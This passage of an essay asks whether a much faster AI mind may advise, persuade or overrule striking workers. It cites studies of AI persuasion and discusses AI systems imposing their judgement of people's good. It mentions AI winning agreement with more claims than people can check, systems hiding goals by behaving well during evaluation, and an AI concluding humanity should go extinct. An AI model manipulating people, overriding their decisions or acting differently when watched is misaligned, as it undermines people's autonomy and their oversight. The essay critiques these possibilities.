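To learn whether the strikers would enjoy running the factory, the fast mind can read every study of worker-run firms within hours. It can also interview thousands of people at once, so it may learn far more about them than any party did. But it would have to wait five years to find out how these strikers would feel after five years of running this factory, and at its speed of thought that wait would be 5,000 years. A simulation would be quicker, but would only show what follows from the fast mind's existing assumptions about the strikers.

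Waiting might also distort the fast mind's judgement. If the strikers postpone a decision for a year, the delay seems to the fast mind like a thousand years, so it may come to regard the delay as an emergency even if the strikers lose nothing by it.

Some minds might differ from ours in more than speed. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve them. In one of his stories, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what people understand. It decides that they would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. A "lowly ant spaceship engineer" builds the ships, though everyone knows the Council was divided over the decision.

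Conitzer doubts that there is any fact about what ants would want from space travel, because an ant that understood the question would no longer be much like an ant. He thinks that if the Council gave up on interpretation and simply maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be relying mostly on its own view of what is good for them. Railton's Lonnie could recognise his own concerns in his fully informed self's advice to drink clear fluids, but the ants could not recognise theirs in the Council's plans.

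The strikers are better placed than the ants because, if the fast mind differs from them only in speed, they could follow its reasoning given enough time. But they have to answer the employer today. Suppose the mind thinks a thousand times faster than they do and writes 1,000 words of notes for every day of thinking a person would need. In two weeks it would write 14 million words. A striker reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need almost four months to read them, without stopping to check anything.

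Other fast minds could check the notes, but their agreement might be weaker evidence than it seems. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, discuss Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that large groups can be very reliable even if their members are only slightly better than chance. If each of 101 advisers has a 55% chance of being right and they make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. But if they are copies of one system and all make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 55% of the time. Independence is often unrealistic for human voters too, as Steingrüber and Baum point out, but human voters are at least not copies of one another.

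### Producing agreement

A fast mind might not need to overrule the strikers if it could persuade them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Compared with a chat on a neutral subject, the AI moved opinion by about 13 points, elite debaters (including four world champions) by 8.3, and ordinary people by 4.7. Of those who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human.

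The AI wrote replies averaging 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had spent about eight hours practising with a coaching tool. The AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation at full speed, compared with about 12 when slowed down. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people mostly couldn't tell them apart. Much of the AI's advantage therefore seems to have come from making more claims than people could check.

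Persuasion can also change what people do. Hackenburg and colleagues let participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised average giving by about 21 pence, while professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizable effects on political behaviour.

These results suggest that a fast mind could win over many of the strikers in one conversation, though they may overstate how easy that would be. The researchers paid the participants, whose conversations about policy typically lasted about 14 minutes. They acknowledge that such sustained attention would be hard to get outside a paid survey.

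A fast mind that won the strikers over might not keep their agreement. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If the strikers' average support for holding out started at 45 out of 100, similar effects would raise it to about 58 on the day of the conversation, but months later it would be back down to about 47. A vote that evening would therefore be poor evidence of what they would think after consideration.

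But a fast mind could keep the conversation going for years, and nobody has tested that. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that AI can become very good at satisfying wants it has helped create. People's choices would then be weak evidence of what is good for them. Bernard Williams's principle about acceptance produced by power would apply to a fast mind as much as to a ruling party.

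### Where the comparison with a party fails

Minds that think much faster than people can build a record of results that others can check, which vanguard parties never had. Shah and colleagues point to AI's unprecedented successes in solving mathematical problems and to scientific discoveries, such as a search that found 2.2 million new crystals, including 380,000 stable materials. Mathematicians can check a proof, and chemists can try to make a crystal, without trusting the system that proposed it.

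A fast mind also may not share a party's motives. Party members may hope for office, fear arrest or want to justify the years they gave to the cause. An AI system has no career to protect, but its developers may have commercial or political interests. Its training may also give it goals that nobody intended, such as the city planner's goal of getting one particular plan adopted. An enhanced human could be as ambitious as anyone else.

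Developers can test an AI system in ways that nobody could test Lenin. They could give it a thousand invented strikes, including some in which the evidence favours accepting the employer's offer, and see whether it always recommends holding out. The results would be good evidence about its biases if it behaved the same way outside the test. But Shah and colleagues warn that a system with hidden goals might behave well while its developers are evaluating it.

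It is less clear that success in mathematics makes a system a good judge of people's interests. Other people can check whether a proof is valid, but they cannot check every claim about what is good for someone in the same way. The fast mind's advice to the strikers mixes claims that they could test with one that they could not:

| What the fast mind claims | How the strikers could check it | How long that would take |
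|---|---|---|
| Rents will rise faster than wages | Compare rents and wages | A year or two |
| The works would stay solvent if workers helped to run it | Run a trial | Several years |
| Most strikers would come to enjoy having a say | Ask those who took part in the trial | Several years, and their answers may differ |
| Having a say is worth the risk of losing the raise | No measurement settles this, so each striker has to weigh it | No fixed time |

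If the fast mind has often been right about rents, the strikers have good reason to trust its next forecast of rents and some reason to trust its forecasts about the firm, but much less reason to let it decide how much risk they should take.

A much faster mind's record could extend beyond mathematics and rents. Suppose it predicted how 500 people would feel two years after changing jobs, and was consistently more accurate than they were. That would be serious evidence against Railton's expectation that people are ordinarily the best judges of their own interests. A striker would be foolish to ignore such an adviser. But he might still take the raise because his daughter needs the money now, even if he accepted its forecast that he would be happier helping to run the works.

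Conitzer raises the possibility that there are objective moral facts, in which case a superintelligent system might be better than we are at finding them. He adds that the right thing to do might be to let humanity gradually go extinct and to fill the universe with a society of lizards. A fast mind that reached that conclusion could hardly claim to be only carrying out our wishes.

### Advising, persuading and overruling

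A fast mind that advises the strikers gives them its conclusion, reasons and doubts, and accepts whatever they decide. One that persuades them aims for a particular decision, and one that overrules them acts on its own decision regardless of theirs. Vanguard parties often needed soldiers to get their way, but a fast mind might need only conversation, so the difference between advice and persuasion would matter more.

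In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI to help people flourish as well as avoid harm. They ask when a system may resist what a person says he wants for the sake of his long-term good, who has standing to define that good, and to whom the system should be accountable. They leave these questions open, but distinguish "consented guidance", in which people authorise a system to help them live up to their own goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets the goals. They also think systems should express their uncertainty, because one that always seems certain "becomes an authority".

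Consent works well for decisions that affect one person. A striker might ask an AI to keep him from spending his savings. By contrast, *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) describes someone who buys a monitoring system to keep another person safe, although that person cares more about privacy. Consent is harder to get for a strike, because one worker cannot authorise a fast mind to decide for the others. The workers would have to authorise it together, presumably by a vote, and be able to withdraw that authority later.

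Steingrüber and Baum argue that being certain which norms are correct could justify imposing them through AI. Because reasonable people disagree, they say, we lack this justification, but democratic decisions might provide a political one. They conclude that a mix of expert judgement and public participation, with safeguards against anyone monopolising AI, may work better than either alone. Estlund's objection also applies to their claim that certainty could justify imposing norms.

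A fast mind limited to giving advice would be unable to prevent some harms. In one of Conitzer's stories, the ants' human servants may give them information but may not intervene. When a fungus spreads, the humans understand what is happening but cannot explain infectious disease to an ant, and many ants die. In another story, the humans may act, but only in ways that ants can recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony, but they cannot develop an antifungal drug, and many colonies still collapse.

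Unlike the ants, people can rely on trials. Most patients do not understand the chemistry of their medicines, but they can authorise a treatment because trials show that it works. A fast mind could likewise ask the strikers to let it run one workshop for six months, and agree that they could stop the trial at any time. They could then decide whether they liked the results without reading 14 million words.

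If the fast mind first argued its case to the strikers, it should do so at a pace they could follow, and a rival system should argue for the raise. The experiment with the slowed-down AI suggests that this would remove much of the fast mind's unfair advantage. The strikers could also wait a few weeks before voting, because initial agreement with an argument tends to fade.

Overruling a person is easiest to justify in emergencies like Mill's collapsing bridge, and a fast mind would notice more of these than we do. If it sees a metal press about to crush a worker's hand, it may stop the machine without asking. The worker does not want to lose his hand, there is no time to consult him, and he can restart the press a moment later. None of this is true of the strikers' decision about the raise. If a fortnight is too short for the fast mind to explain its reasons, it can ask the strikers to seek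 more time from the employer, and they can refuse.
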